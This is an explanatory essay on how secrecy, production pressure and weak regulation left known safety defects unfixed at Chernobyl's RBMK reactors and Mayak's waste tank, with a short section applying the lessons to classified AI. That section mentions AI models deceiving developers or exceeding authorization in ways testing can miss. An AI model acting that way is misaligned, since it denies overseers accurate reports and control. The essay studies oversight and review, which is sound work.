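# How state secrecy hid safety defects in nuclear and weapons programs, and what this suggests about classified AI

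## How secrecy can keep a known danger from being fixed

In 1983, engineers at Ignalina, a nuclear power station in Soviet Lithuania, measured a fault in the shutdown system of the RBMK, the reactor type also used at Chernobyl in Ukraine. Under some conditions, the rods meant to stop the reactor initially increased its power. The chief designer told the other RBMK stations about the fault and promised to change the design, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He never made the change, and Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded in April 1986.

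Several twentieth-century nuclear and weapons programs ran for years with a safety defect that someone inside them knew about. A safety defect is a feature of a design, plant or procedure that can cause serious harm under realistic conditions. Most of these programs operated under state secrecy, in which a government legally restricts who may know something and punishes people who break the restriction. Company confidentiality is weaker because a firm can dismiss or sue an employee who talks but cannot imprison them.

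The Ignalina measurement does not fit very well with the idea that secrecy caused the accidents, because the warning did reach the other stations. The IAEA's advisers pointed to poor communication among designers, operators and regulators, unclear lines of responsibility, and a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Secrecy may have contributed to all three problems or may have been irrelevant, and only the details of a case can show which.

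### Plutonium, contamination and the curie

Reactors and atomic bombs both work by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In a reactor, operators hold the chain reaction steady by moving neutron-absorbing control rods in and out of the core. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from that steady state, and power rises when it is positive.

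Plutonium is a metal that hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it when uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, captures neutrons. Workers then dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves intensely radioactive liquid waste. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb, which uses conventional explosives to compress the plutonium and set off a runaway chain reaction. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air. Its radiation barely penetrates skin, but inhaled dust can lodge in the lungs for years and cause cancer.

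Radioactive contamination is radioactive material where it isn't wanted, such as in soil, milk or a worker's clothes. Exposure to a radiation source ends when a person walks away from it, but contamination can go home with them. The older literature gives amounts of radioactive material in curies. One curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second, roughly the activity of a gram of radium, but the unit doesn't measure harm. A curie of plutonium-239, which weighs about 16 grams, does quite different damage in the body from a curie of iodine-131, which weighs about 8 millionths of a gram.

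### Classification and need-to-know in the United States

Classification is the formal marking of information as secret, so that only cleared people may see it. The general American rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, a post from ISOO, the office that oversees the system. To classify something, an official must judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. How serious the damage would be determines whether the information is marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

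The subjects eligible for classification include the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and installations that relate to national security, a category that bears directly on safety. When a document describes a badly designed valve, a safety engineer will see a defect and a security officer may see a vulnerability, and both can be right.

The order bars officials from classifying information to hide a breach of law, an error or an embarrassment. People who hold classified information may challenge its classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. Outsiders have a weaker remedy, because they can request a declassification review only of specific information and so must know roughly what they are looking for.

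The rule for atomic information is older and stricter. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Officials normally had to find a reason to make information secret, but under the Act a measurement at a plutonium plant was secret as soon as someone made it. The history *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress had in effect continued the wartime controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. The U.S. Code still includes the category of Restricted Data.

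The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on a person's character, associations and loyalty before he could see such data. Anyone who disclosed the data with reason to believe that this would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, and anyone who intended to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. An engineer who told a town about a leak would hardly have intended that. But he could not be sure how a prosecutor would read "reason to believe", and he risked losing his clearance, and with it his job, in any case.

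The Act called for a "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", and according to *Control of Information*, a paper on the Commission's policy, the Commission recognised the dangers of "security blanketing" in its rules. The larger problem was that the Act gave one body so many jobs. The Commission owned nearly all the plants that made fissionable material, set their safety standards, inspected the contractors who ran them and decided what the public could read about them. A joint committee of eighteen senators and representatives oversaw the Commission and could summon witnesses, but the Act made the Commission itself responsible for keeping the committee informed.

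Compartmentation divides secret information into pieces, and even people with clearance may see a piece only if they need it for their job, a test called need-to-know. This is sensible because a spy or defector can then give away only part of the information. A physicist who arrived at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1957 with a full clearance recalled in Inference, a review magazine, that for days nobody told him or his office-mate anything, including what they should be doing. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog reproduces the recollection of a laundry worker at the wartime uranium works in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who found that her job "just didn't make any sense at all".

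At Oak Ridge, people inside the secret also managed to deal with a danger. In 1944 officials there lacked current information on how to avoid a catastrophe, according to *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, on the local visitors' site Explore Oak Ridge. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily, so an amount of enriched uranium that is harmless when dry can start a chain reaction in solution. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, sent the physicist Richard Feynman. By his own account, quoted on the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013), Feynman insisted that the staff could not obey safety rules "unless they understand how it works", and that Los Alamos would otherwise take no responsibility for the plant. The managers agreed. Feynman may have exaggerated his own role, but it is plausible that someone with a clearance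 and a powerful sponsor got an exception to the need-to-know rule.

### The Soviet closed cities

From 1946 the Soviet state built ten closed nuclear cities to produce plutonium and enriched uranium and to design and assemble warheads. None appeared on maps. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that double fences surrounded the cities and that new residents signed an agreement not to reveal even the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Censors read the mail, and until 1957 residents needed permission for each trip outside. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the cities' isolation and evasive vocabulary came from the Gulag, the Stalinist prison-camp system, whose inmates also did much of the building.

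In documents, each closed city went by the name of a real town, typically 50 to 100 kilometres away according to the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, followed by a postal number. The warhead laboratory at Sarov was at first called Arzamas-60. Officials changed this to Arzamas-16 because the 60 could reveal that it was 60 kilometres from Arzamas, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Institutes in open cities also used post-box numbers to conceal their identities. In a 1984 letter about the Ignalina measurement, translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, the sender is "post box A-7291", and the translator could not identify several of the addressees. The power stations on the mailing list, including Chernobyl, appear under their own names.

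Secrecy could even determine where a plant was built. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, urged his superiors to put the first plutonium complex beside Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, because lake water would make cooling towers unnecessary and no steam would reveal the site. Secrecy also extended beyond the weapons program. The writer Vladislav Larin, whom Bukharin quotes, recalled that as late as the 1980s secrecy stamps covered everything even remotely connected with advanced technology, and that only the Chernobyl disaster forced the censors to allow open publication on the real state of the nuclear industry.

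### Five steps from detection to repair

Surfacing a defect means taking it all the way from the first sign to the repair, and this takes five steps:

1. Somebody detects the defect.
2. Somebody records it.
3. The knowledge reaches the people at risk, who may be operators of a sister plant, workers on the floor or a town downwind.
4. An independent body with the power to act learns of it.
5. The people responsible for the system correct it.

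Workers who don't understand their own jobs are unlikely to recognise an odd result, because they don't know what a normal one looks like. Some Soviet rules punished the curiosity that helps people find faults. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018), which draws on declassified intelligence files, reports that guards at the underground plutonium plant of Krasnoyarsk-26 could not even speculate about its purpose, because a regulation made "excessive curiosity" an offence. The same files describe German scientists who had worked on liquid-metal cooling for Soviet reactors. Classification kept them from learning the results, so they could not find out whether their work had been sound. Poor analysis has a similar effect even in a plant without secrecy, because nobody will find a fault in how a reactor behaves at low power if nobody calculates that behaviour.

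A warning that nobody writes down is lost when the person who had it forgets it. At Mayak, the plutonium complex in the closed city of Ozersk, the former manager Mikhail Gladyshev recalled that his staff packed plutonium paste into a box without knowing how much it held. Even when he was chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans, and all the documents existed in single copies. Scientists at Arzamas-16 wrote their reports by hand because the authorities distrusted typists. Code names for materials changed from time to time and differed between plants, so a reader at one plant could not easily have used a report from another. Production targets can also keep warnings out of the record, even without secrecy, because a manager who will miss his quota if he stops the line has a reason to leave a small mishap out of the log.

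State secrecy acts most directly on the third step, because the law forbids that step itself. It limits what cleared staff can tell one another and the public. Gladyshev wrote of "double risks—losing health and losing freedom", and someone who faces prison for talking is likely to hesitate before warning a neighbour. Ordinary organisations have milder deterrents that may work nearly as well. An engineer who contradicts his superiors may lose a promotion, and a firm that sells reactors has a commercial interest in not alarming its customers.

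Independent review means examination by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did. In a secret program every reviewer needs a clearance, often from the organisation under review, which leaves fewer possible reviewers and gives that organisation a say in who they are. Newspapers, courts and university scientists are mostly excluded. Reviewers with clearances can still be independent if they report to someone else, and even a regulator without clearance can be useless if it lacks the staff or the authority to stop a plant. A review of the fourth step therefore has to examine both what reviewers can see and what they have the power to do about it.

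Correction is the step that secrecy affects least directly, because the people who can repair a system usually have the clearance to know what is wrong with it. But they may not be under pressure to fix it. When no voter, customer or insurer knows of a defect, they need only weigh the repair against the budget and the schedule, and they can put it off for years. Public knowledge of a danger does not guarantee a repair either. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American civil power station, led to far-reaching changes elsewhere, and its lessons were publicly available, but the IAEA pointed out that the Soviet Union had not acted on them by 1986.

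### Four questions for each case

We can compare the cases by asking who knew about the defect, who was at risk or could have acted but did not know, what kept them from knowing, and how the defect eventually became known.

The third is the hardest, because when a secret plant is also under production pressure and has a weak regulator, any or all of these could explain why a defect was not fixed. Evidence that points to secrecy in particular includes a classification stamp on the relevant report, an order not to tell, a refused clearance, or a threat of prosecution. But if people with full access and full authority knew of a defect and left it alone, secrecy did not keep the knowledge from them, though it may have spared them awkward questions from outside. Three Mile Island is a useful comparison because a warning went astray there without state secrecy.

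How a defect came out shows which channel exposed it, whether an internal reviewer, a court, a foreign laboratory or the accident itself. The record supports only limited conclusions, because it omits defects that never came out and many that engineers with security clearances quietly repaired.

### Alignment failures and cross-lab evaluation

A fault in an AI system can follow the same five steps. An alignment failure occurs when an AI model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, for instance by deceiving them or exceeding its authorization. Like the fault in the RBMK's rods, it may appear only under particular conditions, so a developer can test a model at length and still miss it.

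In a cross-lab evaluation, one AI developer uses its own methods to test another developer's model. This counts as independent review because the tester did not build the model and does not answer to the company that did, but the tester may be a competitor and cannot order a repair. In a classified AI program, where a state keeps the existence, methods or results of the work secret, another developer could test the model only if the state cleared its staff, and they could report their findings only to other people cleared to hear them.

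## The RBMK reactor before Chernobyl

The RBMK was a Soviet power reactor in which water boiled inside some 1,700 vertical tubes, making steam that drove the turbines. The tubes ran through a graphite stack 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, which slowed the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. By 1986 the Soviet Union had brought fifteen RBMKs into operation. Two design defects combined to destroy the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. The chain reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam, and the shutdown rods could raise the power before they lowered it. Soviet engineers had measured both effects years before the accident.

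The main source on both is INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. It includes the findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, an engineer who had restarted Chernobyl's surviving reactors and then joined the state nuclear regulator. His background may have inclined him towards the operators. But a second Soviet report in the same volume, signed by the managers of the institute that designed the reactor, reached much the same conclusions about the causes, as Steinberg pointed out to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

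### Why boiling sped up the reaction

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. It equals (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, so it is zero at steady power. At a reactivity of 0.001, each generation is about 0.1 percent larger than the last. Because a generation in a graphite reactor lasts only about a thousandth of a second, the power would nearly triple every second.

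Operators can control a reactor only because some neutrons arrive late. Most come directly from a splitting nucleus, but a few come from the fragments, which decay seconds or even a minute later. The delayed neutron fraction, written β (beta), is the share of neutrons that arrive late. The IAEA's figures imply a β of about 0.005 for an RBMK with partly used fuel. While reactivity is below β, the reaction cannot grow without the late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for a machine or a person to respond. Once reactivity passes β, the immediate neutrons can keep the reaction growing on their own.

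Engineers call steam bubbles in a reactor's cooling water "voids". The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when another one percent of the coolant's volume turns to steam. In most Western power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the reaction dies down when the water boils away. In the RBMK, graphite did most of the slowing, and the water mainly absorbed neutrons. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs fewer neutrons, so more steam meant more power, which in turn made more steam.

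The strength of this effect depended on the fuel. Operators started a new reactor with about 200 extra absorbers in the core because fresh fuel is very reactive. With these in place, a total loss of water would have lowered reactivity by about 2β. Operators removed the absorbers as the fuel burned. Once a reactor had settled into its normal refuelling routine, each extra percent of steam added 0.0002 to 0.00025 to the reactivity, so turning all the water to steam would have added 0.020 to 0.025, or 4β to 5β.

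The middle of that range is 0.0225. Subtracting β, because the delayed neutrons arrive too late to matter, leaves 0.0175. Each generation is then about 1.75 percent larger than the last, and the power doubles every 40 generations, or about 25 times a second. Hot fuel absorbs more neutrons, which would have slowed the growth somewhat, but the emergency rods took 18 seconds to go in.

According to the IAEA, the design documents gave the void coefficient as negative for both a new core and normal operation. But Steinberg's commission found that the designers had expected a high positive coefficient, because they wanted to get as much energy as possible out of each load of fuel. For the worst accident they planned for, the rupture of a main coolant pipe, they calculated that reactivity would rise to 2β and then drop below zero as the last of the water boiled off. Because they expected the reactor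 to shut itself down, they did not consider how the control rods would do it. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 instead showed reactivity rising to 5β and causing a runaway reaction.

Measurements had contradicted the design long before that. Tests that began in 1973 at the Leningrad station's first reactor showed that the coefficient rose from −0.22β with 211 extra absorbers in the core to +5.1β with 32. Chernobyl's first two reactors reached 4.9β and 5.3β. At such values, power could become uneven across the core within about three minutes, and in 1976 the industry decided to switch to slightly richer fuel and add a local control system. The coefficient still approached 5β as the new fuel aged. The commission found that designers, operators and the regulator had all given the measurements too little weight. Secrecy is a poor explanation for this, because the figures came from the stations'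 own reactors.

The danger was greatest at low power, where a small rise in power produces a disproportionate amount of steam. There the effect of the steam outweighed the steadying effect of hot fuel, so any rise in power caused a further rise. Nobody had calculated or measured these effects below half power. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991 that the station's specialists had measured the overall effect of a power change only near full power, where it was negative, and that the operators used those results day to day.

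### Rods that raised the power first

Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 control rods. Most of them had a 4.5-metre graphite rod, called a displacer, hanging from the bottom. When an operator raised the neutron-absorbing part out of the core, the displacer took its place and kept water from filling the channel. Water absorbs neutrons, so it would have reduced the effect of pulling out the rod. But the displacer was shorter than the core. When the rod was fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below.

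An emergency shutdown, or scram, sent the rods down at about 0.4 metres a second. At the top of the core, the absorbers entered and weakened the reaction. At the bottom, graphite pushed out the column of water for roughly the first three seconds. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger. Whether total power rose or fell depended on where in the core most of the fission was taking place. The RBMK was so large that its upper and lower halves could behave almost like separate reactors, especially when xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had collected between them. Power in the lower half could then rise uncontrollably while the upper half was shutting down.

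A rod that already stood well inside the core did much less harm, because it had little or no water left to push out at the bottom and its absorber began to work at once. Operators tracked such rods through the operating reactivity margin, the absorbing power still in the core expressed as a number of standard rods. Calculations after the accident showed that a scram reduced reactivity strongly with a margin of 30 rods, but took out less than one β in the first six seconds with 15, the minimum that the rules allowed. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

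Even without the displacers, the rods would have been slow because they had to push through narrow channels full of water. The rods of other reactor types took two to four seconds to insert, according to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the Chernobyl plant's own history of the disaster. The designers' early draft of 1965 was better, with absorbers and displacers as long as the core and 68 emergency rods. The absorbers and displacers were shorter in later versions, and Chernobyl's fourth reactor had only 24 emergency rods.

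### What became of the warnings

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad's first reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the channel. In May 1976 a commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the RBMK's design and also ran the weapons program, concluded that the steam effect was still an unsolved problem and that the reactor could not stop the reaction fast enough to counter it. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. In 1995, again in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov added that the experts had also recommended a new rod design, and that the ministry's scientific council had set a limit of 0.5 percent, or about one β, on the steam effect.

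Steinberg's commission inferred from the recommendations that the ministry's experts had seen the Leningrad accident as a design failure. The commission found the official explanation unconvincing. The Leningrad operators had been running the reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, as the Chernobyl operators did ten years later.

Nobody told the people in charge of the other RBMKs what had really happened at Leningrad. According to Chernobyl NPP, its staff knew practically nothing about the accident. Dyatlov writes that the regulations after Leningrad required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods and required a shutdown below 15. Chernobyl's staff thought this was meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. None of the reactor's documentation warned them that at a low margin the scram system itself could drive the power up.

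A fuel failure at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982 is a less clear case. The IAEA's advisers saw it and the Leningrad accident as signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK, to which the industry responded with very limited changes at most. The station's history lists the 1982 failure among the accidents that the authorities concealed. The people who worked there almost certainly knew about it, but they may not have learned what it implied about the design.

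Knowledge of the rod fault spread more widely. Engineers found the effect in the tests at Ignalina in November and December 1983, and also while starting up Chernobyl's fourth reactor in the same period. The designers may have known of it sooner. Steinberg's commission cites a February 1977 proposal by the chief designer to offset the effect by inserting short absorbers into the bottom of the core during a scram. Most RBMKs, including the fourth at Chernobyl, never got this change. After the 1983 tests, the reactor's scientific supervisors warned that a scram could add reactivity when a station had cut its power to half, because the margin shrank and the power distribution became distorted. They thought it likely that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations".

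Forgotten Chernobyl published a much calmer letter to the stations, signed in February 1984 by Y. M. Cherkashov, a deputy head of the design institute. He wrote that the 24 emergency rods at Ignalina had together added 0.03β of reactivity in the first part of their travel. Nobody had seen the effect when all the rods dropped at once, because some always stood partway in. He called the effect a known phenomenon on which decisions had already been made. As a temporary measure, he proposed that stations with the standard RBMK fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. Later, the designers might lengthen the link between rod and displacer, or do without displacers.

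A station director who read this would have learned how the effect worked but not how dangerous it was. Dyatlov later cited calculations in which the scram at Chernobyl added about one β, more than thirty times the figure in the letter. The proposed remedy was also weak. Steinberg's commission calculated that a station could have obeyed the 150-rod limit and still run with a margin of three to five rods. The limit never entered the operating instructions. The design organisation had announced that it would impose one, but as far as the IAEA's advisers could tell, everyone then forgot about it.

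According to Dyatlov, a new rod design was ready in December 1984. That month, a council of the ministries concerned approved measures to bring the existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules, but its experts passed over some of the characteristics that mattered at Chernobyl. The ministry kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from the stations. The warning about the scram effect did reach station directors, but in reassuring terms, and it went no further.

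### The accident and the Soviet account of it

The test on the night of 25–26 April 1986 was supposed to show whether a turbine, spinning down after losing its steam, could power the coolant pumps until the diesel generators started. The controller of the Kiev power grid needed the electricity and delayed the test nine hours, with the reactor at half power. Soon after midnight the power fell almost to zero. The operators pulled out more control rods to raise it and settled at 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 in the test plan. The reactivity margin was then about eight rods, as specialists later calculated from a magnetic tape. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button. Alarms for excessive power followed three seconds later, and within ten seconds instruments registered the rupture of fuel channels.

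Soviet scientists presented their explanation at an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They disclosed the positive void coefficient but not the fault in the rods. They said the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff.

The outside experts largely accepted this. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, praised the "frank and open presentation" and stated that the operators had withdrawn most of the rods deliberately and in violation of the rules. It blamed the scram's failure on the rods having too far to travel, which was true but left out the worst part. It also gave the minimum margin as 30 rods, which was the limit introduced after the accident. In April the limit had been 15. The advisers could not easily have caught such errors, because they lacked the evidence to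 judge the operating rules against the reactor's design. They did warn that it would be surprising if a report written so quickly proved correct in every detail.

By then several people in the Soviet Union had given a better explanation. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, Volkov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute's RBMK safety group, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the cause was the design of the core and the rods. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. Dyatlov claimed that the authorities quickly got rid of Volkov by giving him an invalidity pension. At the end of May a group of experts from the Ministry of Power also listed the rods and the void coefficient among the causes. The Kurchatov Institute compared thirteen scenarios with the recorded data and found that only the one involving the rod displacers fitted. Yet, according to Steinberg, the same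 institute prepared the report for Vienna.

In June an interdepartmental council met twice and attributed the accident to staff errors alone. Its chairman, Aleksandrov, was judging a reactor that his own institute had supervised. Chernobyl NPP writes that the government's commission of inquiry had blamed two ministries and the regulator as well as the station's managers, but that the authorities published only the findings against the managers. Steinberg believes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, also reached a fairly objective verdict that June. At the time he could read only a report in *Pravda* that gave no details, and he can only assume that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building then persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

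### How the rod fault came out

Western analysts found the rod fault by trying to reproduce the accident. In Vienna the Soviet delegation had provided data on rod positions and the distribution of power just before the explosion. Power peaked near the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less used and the void coefficient therefore smaller. When some analysts put this distribution into their models, they had difficulty getting the power to rise as fast as the Soviet account required. They looked for something else that could have added reactivity and identified the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987, although their report there still defended the official account.

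The fuller correction came from inside the Soviet Union. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give his commission the recordings from the reactor's instruments. The deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let the commission use the evidence from the criminal case instead, a set of radioactively contaminated papers in a separate room at the court. Steinberg also stressed that specialists from the secretive ministry's own institutes had produced most of the important studies, some at his request. His account suggests that the institutes' leaders were more of an obstacle than their engineers.

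INSAG-7 appeared in November 1992 and withdrew or weakened most of the charges against the operators:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | No rule forbade it, though one should have. |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer had authorised this, as the rules allowed. It had no effect on the accident. |
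| They blocked the automatic scram for the loss of both turbines. | Procedures required this at low power. The scram might only have destroyed the reactor earlier. |
| They disabled the scram for low water in the steam drums. | A scram at a lower water level remained active. |
| They ran with too small a margin. | They did, and it was more dangerous than the 1986 report had recognised. |

The advisers thought the rods had probably caused the final surge, but would not say so for certain. They added that it hardly mattered, since the fault could have caused such an accident and the industry had known of it for years, which they called "reprehensible".

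### How far the operators were to blame

The advisers used the same word for the operators. When the staff could not get the reactor back to 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot, although they knew the reactor's condition was far from what the plan intended. They had also pulled out nearly all the control rods, which would have weakened the scram even if the rods had been sound. Earlier, they had run the reactor at half power for about eleven hours with the emergency cooling off. This did not affect the accident, but the advisers thought it showed a poor attitude to safety.

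Dyatlov had an obvious interest in disputing this. He had drawn up the test program and was in the control room that night, where he received burns and a severe dose of radiation, and he spent almost four years in prison. He said he had chosen 700 megawatts because he expected to test some steam valves first, which needed a lot of power, and not for any safety reason. When the valve tests were dropped, he said, he stayed at 200 because that was enough and the regulations permitted it. The advisers believed that the staff had been unable to reach 700. In either version, the operators broke no rule about power.

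Dyatlov conceded more about the margin. He wrote that the operators had overlooked its fall from 15 rods to 8 and had those seven rods on their conscience. But the control room had no instrument that showed the margin. A computer 50 metres away calculated it, which took five minutes according to Dyatlov and ten to fifteen according to the IAEA, so the result was of little use while conditions were changing. Meanwhile, the operator might have to make a thousand adjustments an hour.

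Dyatlov also argued that the missing rods had made little difference. Citing a Russian journal article, he said that a change of 25 rods alters the steam effect by 0.5 percent, so seven rods added 0.14 percent to an effect that was already 2.5 to 3 percent. His arithmetic is right, but it covers only the steam effect and leaves out the defect in the control rods. The margin mattered at least as much for that defect, because a scram with a margin of 15 rods would have removed a little reactivity, while a scram with 7 added it.

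Steinberg's commission gave Dyatlov better support. If a grid fault made the automatic system cut a reactor from full power to 200–300 megawatts, xenon could reduce a legal margin of 26 rods to below 15 within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down might then have caused a similar accident without any mistake by the staff. Dyatlov was also right that nobody could expect operators to compensate for a defect they had never heard of. But his 1991 conclusion that the design was the "sole reason" for the disaster goes too far. The crew could have shut the reactor down when the power collapsed and postponed the test. Even that might not have been safe, since the commission suspected that by half past midnight any scram would have damaged the core.

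### Secrecy, production and the regulator

Secrecy is most plausible as an explanation for the operators' ignorance of the Leningrad accident. If they had known that a reactor had damaged itself while running with a low margin, they would have had a reason to treat the margin as a danger limit. Even here the evidence is incomplete. The sources describe a false official cause and people who never heard the true one, but they do not mention a secrecy stamp or an order to keep quiet. The poor communication that the IAEA's advisers criticised may explain some of the ignorance, and the ministry could have kept quiet simply to avoid admitting to a bad design, as companies do.

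Secrecy does not explain why the defects went uncorrected, because the design institute, the scientific supervisors and the ministry all had the access and authority to deal with them. They knew about the void coefficient from the 1970s and the control rods by 1983 at the latest, and they had workable proposals for fixing both. The problem was partly their analysis. Soviet computers were badly out of date, and three-dimensional models that could follow an RBMK through an accident became available only shortly before 1986. Steinberg's commission thought the designers knew about the defects but had never calculated that these could lead to disaster.

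The evidence for production pressure begins with the choice of reactor. Planners compared three types for Chernobyl, and the RBMK came out worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was the easiest to get. The Soviet Union could not make enough of the large steel vessels that its other main reactor type needed. Steinberg adds that the government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export oil and gas. The same priority shaped the scram system. Its designers wrote in their own documents that the RBMKs would supply too much of the grid's power to shut down abruptly in most emergencies, so the system would usually lower the power in a controlled way and keep the station running. Repairs would also have reduced output, because the extra absorbers that lower the void coefficient take up channels that could hold fuel.

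The state committee for nuclear safety was in no position to resist the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, because it was a division of that ministry until 1984. In 1975 the committee and two other supervisory bodies approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors, although the design broke the rules on the void coefficient and emergency shutdown and the report did not list the violations. The IAEA's advisers were sure that a proper independent review would have revealed the defects. By 1984, though, a reviewer would have found little that was not already known. The Soviet system lacked someone outside the ministry who could keep a reactor shut down until its owners had changed the control rods.

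Secrecy may have helped to keep things that way. Steinberg described the ministry as having "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition", and thought this had made it arrogant. After the Three Mile Island accident, according to Chernobyl NPP, the leaders of the Soviet nuclear industry declared that such an accident was impossible under socialism. Foreign reactor physicists lacked the RBMK data they needed to question this claim in detail, and Soviet physicists could not safely question it in public. The effect of secrecy is plausible but hard to separate from that of a one-party state that tolerated little criticism of any industry.

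Secrecy did not prevent the designers from repairing the reactors. Less than six weeks after the explosion, they announced that they would put 30 more absorbers in each core, double the minimum margin and keep the rods 1.2 metres inside the core. Later they added a shutdown system that works in 2.5 seconds. They drew up the first of these measures before the Vienna meeting, while their government was still hiding the rod fault from the rest of the world.

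## The Kyshtym explosion of 1957

On 29 September 1957, a waste tank exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals. Staff had known for more than a year that the tank had no cooling, but had calculated that it didn't need any. Fires broke out the same autumn at two other plutonium plants, Rocky Flats in the United States and Windscale in Britain. The Mayak explosion is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city beside Mayak did not appear on maps until 1989.

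### How the tank dried out

The liquid waste from Mayak's plutonium separation contained most of the fission products, the fragments of split nuclei, which give off heat as they decay. The plant stored this waste 2 kilometres away in stainless-steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, set in concrete-lined trenches and cooled by water-filled heat exchangers.

*Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) explains that the design left no way to repair a damaged heat exchanger. When one developed a fault in 1956, the staff shut it down. Plant specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable, and nobody tried to restore the cooling.

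The tank held about 20 million curies when it exploded, or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ decays per second. If each decay released about 0.7 million electronvolts, a fair average for this mixture, the waste was producing roughly 80 kilowatts of heat. That could boil away three tonnes of water a day if no heat escaped. Some escaped into the concrete and soil, but the tank had over a year to dry out.

The dry residue was explosive because Mayak's process for extracting plutonium left sodium nitrate and sodium acetate in the waste. Hot sodium nitrate gives off oxygen, and acetate burns in it, much as charcoal burns with saltpetre in gunpowder. Kabakchi and his co-authors heated samples of about a tenth of a gram. A mixture with 30 percent acetate reacted violently at 385°C and released 620 kilojoules per kilogram, while one with 10 percent acetate reacted slowly and released 83 kilojoules per kilogram.

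TNT releases about 4,520 kilojoules per kilogram, so the first mixture was about 14 percent as powerful. Thirty tonnes of it would equal 4.1 tonnes of TNT, enough by their formula to throw material a little over a kilometre high, which agrees with the height of the actual cloud. The nuclear writer James Mahaffey, quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters*, puts the explosion at up to 100 tons of TNT. That is hard to believe, because he also estimates that the tank held about 100 tons of waste, so the upper figure would require the waste to be as powerful as TNT.

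The trigger is less certain, though in both accounts the instruments that should have protected the tank failed. Kabakchi and his co-authors blame a spark from a faulty monitoring instrument. Russian radiation researchers, whom Understanding Society also quotes, describe a failure of the temperature-control system in September 1957, after which the salts reached 330–350°C and exploded from heat alone. The laboratory samples reacted at higher temperatures, but a large mass holds heat better than a tiny sample, so its reaction can run away at a lower temperature.

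The sources also disagree about what the staff knew. According to the Environment & Society Portal, nobody noticed that the cooling had failed. Mahaffey writes that the engineers would have had to dig up the tank to mend a broken pipe, so they turned off the water and forgot about it. In the Soviet account, which the *Washington Post* reported in July 1989, the staff shut off the water because of a mistaken calculation, but Soviet officials may have preferred to report an honest error rather than neglect. In two of the three versions, then, the staff shut off the water themselves. If they did, they had detected the defect, and secrecy did not keep it from the people who could have repaired it.

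They could also have found out how dangerous it was, since the experiment that Kabakchi and his co-authors performed is simple. An outside chemist might have suggested it, but the composition of the waste was secret. Production pressure probably mattered more than secrecy. Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and 17,245 Mayak workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958. Plant managers who accepted this were unlikely to stop work over a tank that seemed stable.

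### How far the contamination spread

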